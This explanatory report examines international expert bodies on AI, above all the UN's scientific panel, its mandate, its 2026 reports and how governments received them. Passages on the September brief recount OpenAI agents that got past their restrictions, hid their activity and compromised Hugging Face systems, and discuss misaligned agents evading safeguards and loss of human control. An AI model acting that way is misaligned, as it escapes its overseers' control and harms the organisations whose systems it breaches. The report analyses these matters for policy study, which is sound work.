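# Standing International Expert Bodies on Technical AI Questions and Their Links to Intergovernmental Organisations

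## What a standing international expert body is and which ones exist for AI

A standing international expert body is a permanent group of specialists that tells governments what researchers know, and do not know, about a technical matter. The most famous is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988. The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) dates from 1955. The UN General Assembly created a body for artificial intelligence, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (UN AI Panel), in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Other groups do related work for the OECD, the European Union, and a looser set of governments that have met at AI summits since 2023.

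An intergovernmental organisation is a body whose members are states and which acts under a treaty or charter. The UN, the OECD (whose members are mostly rich democracies) and the EU are examples, though the EU also makes law that applies directly inside its member states. An intergovernmental organisation that creates an expert body, hosts it or receives its findings is that body's parent organisation. The expert body's own members can be governments, as in the IPCC, or individuals, as on the UN AI Panel, whose members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent any government or employer.

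A standing expert body has a continuing mandate, unlike a group that writes one report and disbands. A mandate is the written statement of what a body must do, may do and may not do. The UN has had both kinds of body for AI. Its published answers to common questions describe the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked in 2023 and 2024, as a temporary and policy-oriented group, and the Panel as a standing mechanism that must report every year. Panel members serve three-year terms, and the Panel itself may not be permanent, because its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), allows the Assembly to reconsider the whole arrangement at a review due in 2027.

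The main product of such a body is a scientific assessment, a structured expert judgement of what existing research shows, how certain the findings are and where experts disagree. It involves no new experiments. The Panel's instructions refer to "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so an assessment can be no better than the research the experts are able to see. Weighing that research takes a committee because people from different disciplines and countries have to agree on how far a finding can be relied on, or record that they disagree.

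### Assessing, advising, setting standards, inspecting, regulating

Discussions of international bodies for AI tend to conflate five jobs: assessing, advising, setting standards, inspecting and regulating. For example, if the worry is that a chatbot might help an amateur make a dangerous virus, an assessor judges how much help current models give and how good the experiments behind that judgement are. An adviser also recommends a course of action, such as governments requiring tests before a model's release. A standard-setter defines what counts as an adequate test. An inspector visits the developer and checks that the test happened as described. A regulator can block the release or fine the company.

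In the nuclear field, different institutions do these jobs. UNSCEAR only evaluates the sources, doses and effects of radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent charity, recommends dose limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency writes safety standards, and under separate agreements its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. National regulators issue licences and can withdraw them.

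*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University policy brief by Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), argues that separating assessment from enforcement has kept UNSCEAR neutral and trusted through decades of geopolitical tension. This is plausible, because governments have less reason to fight over a committee that cannot order them to do anything. But by the brief's own account, UNSCEAR also has a narrow subject, gets steady funding from the UN's regular budget and reports directly to the General Assembly. It is hard to tell from one committee which of these features kept it neutral and trusted. The brief also lists drawbacks of the separation. UNSCEAR depends on others to act on its findings, and its mandate excludes economic effects, the benefits of the technology and policy options.

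Of the boundaries between the five jobs, the one between assessing and advising is the hardest to hold. The usual formula, which the General Assembly wrote into the Panel's mandate, is that a report should be policy-relevant but not prescriptive: it informs the choices governments face without recommending one. Suppose a report finds that no published test shows a certain safeguard surviving a determined attacker. That recommends nothing, and yet any minister who reads it will have a fair idea of what to do next. (The choice of which safeguards to look at was already a choice about policy, in a small way.)

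### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

An expert body can limit itself strictly to assessment and still influence no one. The standard vocabulary for explaining why comes from *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a Harvard working paper whose argument later appeared in a journal as *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). The working paper examines why decision makers used some scientific information and ignored the rest, drawing on studies of water management on the US Great Plains, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, international agricultural research, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. It attributes the difference to three properties: salience, credibility and legitimacy.

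Credibility is whether people see the information as scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Most users cannot check this themselves, so they judge by who took part, whether the process looked like science or like bargaining between interests, and whether the organisation has been right before. Relevance, which the literature calls salience, is whether the information bears on a choice the user faces and arrives while that choice is still open. Legitimacy is whether people see the process as unbiased and fair, with their values and concerns taken into account.

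All three are judgements that an audience makes, so the same report can pass with one audience and fail with another. Cash and colleagues describe a threshold for each, and information that falls below any one of them goes unused, however well it does on the other two. They give the Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s as an example of missing relevance. The governments it was meant for had little interest in the questions it asked and largely ignored it. The early IPCC had problems with legitimacy when participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were taking part.

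Improving one property of such a body can weaken another. If officials help choose the questions for a report on AI and jobs, the report is more likely to answer something a labour ministry needs to know. It is also easier to dismiss, because a reader who dislikes the answer can say that politicians steered it. Separating the experts from the officials removes that objection but brings back the risk that a sound report will answer a question no ministry had.

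Doing the work in stages sometimes eases the conflict. The US National Assessment of Climate Change first brought regional groups together to set the agenda, then left the analysis to a narrower group of experts. Some changes help on every count. Including scientists from countries that a panel had left out may bring it new knowledge and questions, as well as making it look fairer.

Cash and colleagues say they found no formula for the balance. They hold that thresholds exist but do not say where any of them lies, so the framework is better at explaining a failure than at predicting one. It also explains failure a little too easily, since any report that governments ignored must have fallen short on something. Its use has nonetheless spread. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, a qualitative study, applies the same three tests to health advice, with "quality"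 in place of credibility. For AI, the tests are most useful as questions to ask about each feature of a body.

### From a Franco-Canadian idea to a UN panel

On 7 June 2018 Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced that Canada and France would seek to create an international panel on AI. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence was to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI", write reports and assessments at its members' request, and coordinate the work of others. It would therefore have combined assessment, advice and promotion. The two governments presented the mandate at a G7 conference in December 2018, but the body launched in 2020 was the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a partnership of governments with expert working groups. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial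 Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* presents it as the result of the 2018 appeal, although it differed from the proposed panel. In 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI.

The idea came back in 2023, after large language models had pushed AI up governments' agendas, and this time nearly everyone who proposed it cited the IPCC as a model. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for a similar body with "scientists, tech companies and independent experts all around the table". According to Science|Business' *State of the Union* (2023), its brief would include minimum global standards for safe and ethical use. That would have gone well beyond the role of the climate panel, which sets no standards.

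A narrower plan followed within weeks. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued for it in an October article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), and eight days later signed a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). The proposed panel would cover only safety and security, leave other research and policy questions to other forums, and acquire no regulatory or policymaking power. It would regularly evaluate what AI systems can do, where they are heading and when they might reach particular milestones. The signatories included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Perhaps for that reason, the plan's provisions on impartiality unusually include protecting corporate intellectual property, so that companies will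 feel comfortable sharing detailed information. There is a practical case for this, since the companies hold much of the evidence, but a panel that depends on their goodwill may find it harder to stay independent of them, even if it treats them impartially.

The UN started from a different concern, that many countries were left out of international AI initiatives. Its Secretary-General convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023 for twelve months, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that seven countries were party to all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, were party to none. Under the three tests, this was a concern about legitimacy, and it explains why the UN version covered the opportunities of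 AI as well as its dangers.

The first of the report's seven recommendations was to create an independent scientific panel of 30 to 50 members. The panel would publish an annual report on capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, a quarterly digest on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. The Advisory Body named the IPCC and UNSCEAR among its precedents but warned against copying any of them directly. It also wrote that AI might require "harder functions", including monitoring, verification and enforcement, if the risks became more acute.

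On 22 September 2024, within days of the report's release, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation in which they decided to establish a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Global Dialogue is a yearly UN meeting where the Panel presents its annual report. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the details from February to August 2025. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes how one provision was weakened in successive drafts. The June draft envisaged a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. By July this had become a negotiated declaration, and the final text provides only for consultations on "common understandings".

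The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 26 August 2025, which Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, thought notable at a time when consensus was hard to reach. An open call for Panel members drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and the Secretary-General recommended 40 people. On 12 February 2026, however, the United States requested a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States objected that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the organisation should keep to its core missions rather than "attempt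 to regulate or stifle" the technology.

This objection is wrong about the Panel's current powers, because the Panel cannot regulate anything and its mandate covers only non-military AI. It is more plausible as a forecast. One resolution created both the Panel and a forum on governance, and the Advisory Body that proposed them had mentioned enforcement as a possible later stage, so a government that opposes enforcement has some reason to resist the Panel and the forum. Better science would not answer the objection, because it concerns legitimacy. The objection also comes from the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

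### The bodies in late 2026

The UN calls its Panel the first global scientific body devoted to AI, and contrasts it with one-off reports. That claim seems overstated given the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom and has appeared in full twice, in January 2025 and February 2026. The Safety Report covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Its chair is the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom the UN Panel elected in March 2026 as one of its two co-chairs, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa. Unlike the Panel, the Safety Report has no parent organisation; the British government supplies its secretariat, the staff who organise the work.

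The other bodies in the table fit the definition only loosely, for different reasons. The OECD's expert groups bring specialists together by topic and advise an organisation that also writes policy principles. The EU's scientific panel works with a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, and can alert it to dangerous models. The network of national AI institutes, which Mishra and Manger trace to the early AI summits, consists of government offices. Several of these offices test models themselves, producing the kind of evidence that the other bodies assess.

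| Body | Parent organisation | Size | Output | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI Panel | United Nations (General Assembly) | 40 members | Annual report; thematic briefs when the Panel sees a need | Global Dialogue; the General Assembly also hears updates up to twice a year |
| International AI Safety Report | None; UK government secretariat | About 100 contributing experts | Recurring full report, with shorter updates between editions | Governments taking part in the AI summits, and the public |
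| OECD expert groups on AI | OECD | No fixed size; several groups by topic | Reports and technical input to OECD guidance | OECD committees and member governments |
| EU scientific panel of independent experts | European Union (European Commission) | Up to 60 members | Advice and alerts on general-purpose AI models | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly of AI Safety Institutes) | None | 10 members at its launch in 2024 (nine countries and the EU) | Joint tests and shared methods for evaluating models | Member institutes and their governments |

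## The tasks an expert body on AI could be given

The UN AI Panel's mandate gives it one main task, summarising research, and allows it to write thematic briefs (short papers on a single matter) whenever it thinks one is necessary. Governments could ask more of an expert body on AI. Seven tasks recur in proposals for such bodies and in the work of existing ones.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Who does it now | What it takes |
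|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising research | Published studies, including some without peer review | A report on what researchers know and dispute | UN AI Panel; International AI Safety Report | Many disciplines and months of reading, but no legal powers |
| Warning early | Test results, incident records, trends | A short alert, before the evidence settles | EU scientific panel, for general-purpose models | Constant monitoring and freedom to speak on thin evidence |
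| Examining an incident | Logs, company records, interviews | An account of what happened and why | Private evaluators, case by case | Forensic skill and access to the evidence |
| Agreeing definitions and measures of capability | Competing terms and tests | Shared terms and test methods | OECD for definitions; the network of national AI institutes for tests | Laboratories, computing power and access to models |
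| Proposing risk thresholds | Measurements, plus a view of how much risk is acceptable | A level at which someone must act | AI companies, for their own models | Authority to make a value judgement |
| Answering governments' questions | A question from a ministry or committee | A specific answer, in time for the decision | OECD expert groups, for OECD committees | Staff, and a rule for choosing among questions |
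| Supporting standards | Findings about which methods work | Technical input for standard-setters | Mostly the standards bodies' own committees | Engineers and a working link to those committees |

Summarising research needs the least cooperation from outsiders, because the studies are already public. It still takes many people. About a hundred experts contributed to the latest full edition of the International AI Safety Report, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel (Bengio, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Published work is also a poor guide to the newest systems. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that companies keep much of the latest data to themselves and that important research often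 appears without peer review. The people who summarise this research must therefore do some of the checking that journals do in other fields. They also learn where research is missing, and a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 used that kind of knowledge to produce a separate document, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

An early warning is worth having only if it comes before the evidence is complete, so some warnings will be false alarms. A body that issues them needs to settle beforehand what would make it speak, or each alarm will turn into an argument about the people raising it. One model comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a scale for loss of control over AI that runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where the means of control have fundamentally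 failed. It keeps patterns that would be worrying if anyone observed them apart from documented evidence that they are occurring. (Somebody would still have to decide when the evidence had moved up a level.)

Logging an AI incident is a much smaller job than investigating one. The OECD runs a monitor that logs incidents, and its entry on the best-known case of 2026, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (OECD, 2026), gives an AI-generated summary and a reason for classing the event as an incident, meaning that harm has occurred, rather than a hazard. Many such entries together can show which kinds of failure are becoming common, but they can't establish why a particular system failed, because that takes logs and internal records. METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the OpenAI case, and its president told a US Senate subcommittee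 about it in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). The UN General Assembly gave its Panel no power to demand records.

Experts can agree on definitions through discussion, but measures of capability are harder because they go out of date. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, says that the best models scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, in 2023 and about 95% by 2026, so the test no longer separates a very capable model from a better one. It also says that models may have memorised the answers or may recognise that they are being tested, and that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, with its tools and users, and not the model alone. The Panel would need a laboratory to produce such measures itself, but the General Assembly told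 the UN to support it within existing resources.

A risk threshold is a level at which somebody has to act, for instance by holding back a release. The leading developers have begun to restrict models that cross their thresholds, but each company defines its own and, as the Panel notes, there is no outside verification. An expert body could propose common thresholds. Part of that work is scientific. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises an amateur's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 2% to 6%. Experts can judge how well the trial supports those figures. Whether 6% is too high depends on how much risk people should bear for the benefits, which scientists have no special authority to decide. In radiation protection, UNSCEAR assesses the evidence, and a separate body, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, judges how much risk is acceptable. A panel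 with a non-prescriptive mandate could help by listing several possible thresholds and identifying which existing models would have crossed each one.

Answering governments' questions makes a body more useful to them but also easier to steer. The General Assembly heard a briefing on the Panel at an informal meeting on 19 June 2026 (transcript in UN, 2026). The Panel has said it is ready to take on new tasks that member states set, but its terms contain no procedure for setting them. With 193 member states, a rule for choosing among requests would matter a good deal. Taking requests in order of arrival would favour countries with large ministries, and voting on every question would be slow.

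An expert body can advise the committees that write international technical standards for AI on which methods researchers have found to work. The main risk is setting standards too early. If scores keep rising as they did on GPQA Diamond, a standard that names a particular test may still be in force after the test has stopped being useful. For now, advice on how to choose tests and when to replace them may be more useful.

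### The Preliminary Report and its evidence dilemma

The Panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The next annual report is to inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Panel concentrated on general-purpose systems and arranged its findings in seven domains:

- AI science, advances and trajectories. Capabilities are still improving fast. In one study the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months.
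- Societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture. The firmest gains come from systems with a single purpose. In India AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, within a care network that could treat the patients it found.
- Economic implications. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw employment fall by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.
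- Security, systems and environmental implications. On a test of reproducing known software flaws, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.
- Human rights, information and democracy. False claims from models tuned for persuasion were as persuasive as true ones.
- Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".
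- Management, governance and reliability. More than 40 types of governance instrument exist, and they rarely measure their own effects in the real world.

The Panel is candid that it could not conclude whether productivity gains on single tasks add up to gains for an economy, how far AI raises the danger of deliberately caused pandemics, or whether governance instruments work. It is less careful elsewhere. According to its summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body of the text gives the comparison year as 1940 and confines the figure to the United States. The Panel also moves from assessing to advising when it writes that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". As a UN body, it might have hesitated before calling a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between developers and states.

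The document's most widely repeated idea is the evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence to decide well, but AI develops faster than research on it, so the evidence may come too late for them to act. In the extreme case, a government that waits for proof that AI can help someone start an epidemic might get that proof only from an actual epidemic. The Panel calls the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and points to tests that keep changing, methods for examining the inside of a model, and monitoring after release, including incident reports.

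Those remedies fall to laboratories, companies and regulators, and they shorten the delay between a new capability and the first good evidence about it. A panel that summarises research can shorten only the later delay, between the evidence appearing and a minister hearing of it. The dilemma also leaves open which mistake is worse. A government that acts early may restrict something harmless or target the wrong danger, and how much that matters is again a value judgement. An expert body can still help by identifying which mistakes would be hard to reverse.

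### A fast task: the September 2026 brief

In July the Panel had named some likely subjects for its briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. Then, on 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, disclosed that it had found and contained an autonomous AI agent inside its systems. The agent came from OpenAI. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and testing had got past their restrictions, concealed some of their activity and compromised parts of both companies' systems, without a human directing the individual steps.

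The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September, 67 days after that disclosure. The Panel's mandate lets it choose its subjects, and it examined what the incident showed about one possible route to losing control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with human intentions. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's independent investigation and earlier research. It was still a synthesis, but it was produced quickly from a small and recent body of evidence, much of which came from the companies involved.

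The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. It concluded that greater capability can help a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) find loopholes and hide its actions. People stopped the agents this time, but that does not show that they will keep control of more capable ones. Failures can also spread across companies and countries, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The Panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, rather than making recommendations.

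The Panel's text does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, or when one might happen. It records that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others dismiss it as highly unlikely. The Panel also does not know whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. The text is an "advance unedited version" that the Panel means to update.

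A single incident can show that something happens outside the laboratory, but not how often. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mostly keeps to that limit. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), which readers in a hurry will see first, does so less well. It acknowledges that the immediate lesson is neglect of basic cybersecurity, but then states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a broad conclusion to draw from one summer at one developer.

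### Synthesis or original research

Negotiators disagreed early about whether the Panel should produce new evidence or only review existing evidence. The first draft of its terms called for the Panel to make assessments, "including by undertaking analysis", and to identify biases in models. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, wanted the text to state clearly that the Panel would do no new research and only collect and distil existing knowledge. It worried that the Panel might duplicate the work of the OECD, the national AI safety institutes or the EU's scientific panel, or reach conclusions that conflicted with theirs. The final wording, which limits the Panel to synthesising and analysing existing research, is close to what the chamber asked for.

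The case for going further is that existing research does not answer the questions governments most need answered. Companies design most of the safety tests of their own systems, and the Panel calls the institutions that could assess those systems independently "embryonic".

It doesn't follow that the Panel should do the research. Forty people without a laboratory could not do much of it, and if they ran their own tests they would then have to weigh their own results against everyone else's. The September brief suggests a better arrangement, in which METR investigated and the Panel assessed. That arrangement works only while somebody outside the companies has the money and the access to investigate. (The ICC's fear of conflicting conclusions seems misplaced, too. If two competent bodies read the same evidence differently, governments ought to know.)

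### A narrow panel or a broad one

The Carnegie paper, which grew out of an expert workshop in July 2024, discusses at length how much one assessment should cover. Pouget and colleagues see drawbacks to both a narrow and a broad scope. Many countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its most advanced dangers, and they may see a report only on those dangers as a decision about whose concerns come first. Without their support, the findings may not be acted on. Even among the governments that backed the International AI Safety Report, the Irish representative recorded a concern that the interim version was "excessively negative" in tone. A comprehensive report takes longer to write and gives governments more to disagree about.

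They proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved as they are in the IPCC. The other, led by independent scientists, would be a narrower yearly assessment of advanced AI published by a different organisation. They thought the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council could each host the yearly assessment, though none was ideal. They doubted that the UN could run both reports without making the yearly one slower and less independent.

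Two reports now exist, but the UN's differs from the one Pouget and colleagues recommended. It is broad, but it is meant to appear every year, and its experts are responsible for the content, which governments do not approve. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on advanced risks and lose the political support that comes from involving governments. Dilution has not been a problem so far. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel, whose *Preliminary Report* cites the Safety Report repeatedly, and the loudest critics complain of too much attention to advanced risks. Political support is harder to judge. The United States voted against the Panel's membership, but it objected to the UN working on AI governance at all, so a bigger role for governments in drafting might not have changed its vote.

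### The exclusion of military AI

The limit on military subjects tightened over a few weeks in 2025. The UN's second revised draft (2025) mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Global Digital Compact. The UN's third revised draft (2025) stated that the resolution as a whole "does not touch" military development or use. The UN's fourth revised draft (2025), dated 17 July, applied the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the General Assembly adopted that wording.

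There is a reasonable case for excluding military AI from the Panel's work. Armed forces keep their systems secret, so the Panel would have little to read. An assessment of weapons would also draw in rivalries that a civilian one has some chance of avoiding. The Assembly would also have found it harder to reach consensus.

The technology does not divide into military and non-military kinds. A model that finds flaws in software is useful for both defending and attacking a power grid, a problem the Panel discusses at length. The Panel has interpreted its mandate as also excluding chemical and biological misuse in the military domain. Under that interpretation, it may assess whether AI would help a terrorist group make a pathogen, but not whether AI would help an army do the same, although much of the evidence would be identical. The September press release then suggested that AI safety may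 be becoming a matter of "collective security", and two days later Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI. The boundary the negotiators drew will probably be hard to maintain.

### Frontier risks, present harms and the definition of AI

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise the Panel's priorities. They ask why it took up the OpenAI case before any other, and why it treated the case as a problem of AI agents rather than a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. They argue that the system did what its makers had built it to do, because it had a fixed goal, no legitimate way left to reach it, and weakly enforced rules. Since the law already makes companies liable for such misbehaviour, they see no need to base the case for action on a disputed story about catastrophe. They also object to some of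 the Panel's language, such as its description of agents "willingly" taking a risk for the benefit of the group, because they do not accept that text from a language model reveals an intention.

The Panel had anticipated some of this. In passages that Tucker and colleagues quote, it traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and it discusses civil liability and its difficulties, such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one firm. The two explanations are compatible. Finding out why an aircraft part cracked in flight does not excuse the airline that skipped the inspection. The objection about language is better founded. The Panel says that words like "seek" and "cheat" are only shorthand for observable behaviour, but that disclaimer does not cover a sentence that attributes a motive.

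Most of the seven domains in the *Preliminary Report* concern harms that are already happening to people, such as sexual deepfakes of children, so the charge that it neglects present harms is weak. The charge is stronger against the Panel's choice of topic for its first brief. Child safety and the environment were on its list, but it published on loss of control, in the week when world leaders gathered in New York. A recent incident and an independent investigation of it clearly justified the timing, but a panel with a broad mandate can't choose topics only in response to incidents that make headlines, because slow harms seldom produce such incidents.

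Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, raises a related objection about the definition of AI. He compares four official definitions and finds that people become less visible in them. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", which the OECD changed in 2023 to objectives that may be "explicit or implicit". The EU's AI Act of 2024 kept the newer phrase but described systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The Panel's definition, "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio argues that this wording, and the Panel's description of systems as learning from "experience", draws attention to what the machine does and away from the people who built it, and that governments will repeat the omission in their policies.

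The Panel was explaining a term to general readers, not drafting a statute, although such definitions can end up in law, as the OECD's did in Europe. Elsewhere in the same document, the Panel states that decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms", and Salvaggio credits it with saying that the main drivers of harm lie in design and deployment. The Panel had a good reason to drop "human-defined objectives", because a trained system may pursue something its developers never specified, which is the subject of the September brief. But that doesn't justify leaving out the developers. Adding a clause saying that people design, train and deploy these systems would meet most of the objection without committing the Panel to any claim about how the systems then behave.

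## How the UN panel reports to governments

The UN AI Panel presents its findings to governments once a year at the Global Dialogue, but governments are not required to respond. Diplomats then write a summary and hold consultations, and the General Assembly reviews the results in September 2027. These steps are set out in General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created both the Panel and the Dialogue. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa co-chair the Panel, while the Dialogue has two ambassadors as co-chairs, with a new pair each year.

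| Step | When | Who must act | What remains optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report | At each Global Dialogue | The Panel presents it, and the Dialogue gives it a place on the programme | Any comment from governments |
| Updates to the General Assembly | Up to twice a year | The Panel's Co-Chairs, who describe its work and hear views | Any decision by the Assembly |
| Co-Chairs' summary | After each Dialogue | The Dialogue's Co-Chairs, who write it | Any mention of the Panel's findings |
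| "Common understandings" | In time for the 2027 review | The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, who consult governments | Any use of the Panel's report |
| Review of the Global Digital Compact | September 2027 | The General Assembly | A decision on the Panel's future |

### Who has to respond to the science

The Dialogue lasts two days at most and takes place alongside another UN conference. The Panel's presentation shares the programme with ministers' speeches and with discussions on themes the ambassadors choose. The Assembly set up the Dialogue to discuss cooperation and compare experience, and gave it no power to adopt rules or to instruct anyone to act on the Panel's findings.

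The updates to the Assembly are meant partly to benefit the Panel, since their stated purpose is "to hear views". They are to take place "up to twice a year", which, read literally, permits a year with none. The Assembly heard a briefing on the Panel at an informal meeting in June 2026, before the Panel had published a report. Thematic briefs have an even less certain route to governments, because the resolution treats them as part of the annual report and names no meeting at which governments would discuss one.

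The Panel's link to the process is weakest in the later steps, which matter most for policy. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The resolution requires them to take into account the summaries of previous Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders, but it does not list the Panel's report. If the ambassadors leave a Panel finding out of their summary, nothing guarantees that the consultations will consider it, though any government can raise it.

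The timing of the Panel's reports makes this problem worse. The Panel published its first report five days before the first Dialogue. If it publishes as close to that year's Dialogue in 2027, governments may have been consulting for months before they see the new evidence.

Only one clause calls for anyone to use the Panel's work. In it, the Assembly "encourages" UN agencies to consider the contributions of the Panel and the Dialogue when they help countries build AI capacity. This could matter more than it appears to, because agencies have programmes they can change. At the Geneva Dialogue, UN officials counted 623 capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN entities. Only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one entity.

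The Panel's leaders defend keeping their work separate from decisions. At a United Nations briefing on 1 July 2026, Bengio said that making recommendations would politicise the Panel and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa thought the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it stayed out of policy. She told journalists that states would discuss what to do the following week in Geneva.

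But the Dialogue doesn't prescribe policy either. Bengio's argument is a good reason for the Panel not to make recommendations, but it doesn't settle whether governments should have to reply to the findings. Governments could reply without committing to anything. The Dialogue's Co-Chairs could list the Panel's main findings in their summary and record which ones governments accept, which they dispute and which nobody mentioned. The resolution lets the Co-Chairs decide what goes in the summary, so they could do this in 2027 without a new mandate.

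### What governments did with the report in Geneva

The first Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives a total of more than 3,000 participants, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) more than 4,200. (The higher figure may include people who registered and stayed at home.)

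António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was the first to use the findings, before the Panel had presented them. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first morning, he drew three warnings from the science, about the speed of AI, the concentration of power over it and the loss of shared truth. He then called for common baselines for the most advanced systems, a child safety pledge, a global fund for AI, and public disclosure by AI companies of their systems' carbon, water and land footprint. The Panel's duty to avoid prescription does not bind the Secretary-General, but a government that suspects the Panel of being a first step towards regulation will have noticed how quickly he moved from its findings to policy proposals.

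Bengio, Ressa and the leaders of the seven working groups presented next. Bengio told delegates that the report made no specific policy recommendations and that making them would be the delegates' role. He added that, in his own opinion, the present path is "seriously dangerous" and member states need to wake up. The handover ended with the words "Please act." Governments asked no questions. The session then closed and the speeches began, with a limit of three minutes for each country and five for leaders and groups of states.

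Twenty-nine people spoke for governments or groups of states that morning. Five of them referred to the Panel's report: Luxembourg, Lesotho, Algeria, Spain, and the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. Kenya thanked Guterres for convening the Panel but did not mention its findings. The count is weak evidence of what governments thought, because speeches lasted three minutes and ministers had had the report for less than a week, but it does show that most speakers came to describe their own policies.

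Speakers who used the findings cited them in support of positions they already held. The Group of 77 said the report confirmed concerns that developing countries had raised throughout the process, chiefly that computing power, data and expertise are concentrated in few hands. It asked for financing, technology transfer and permanent support for capacity-building. Spain's minister took the findings as a warning that time to act was short and asked for independent evaluation and shared standards. Both uses are legitimate, since a report can confirm an existing belief. But none of the five speakers repeated Bengio's main technical point, that nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI system will follow human instructions.

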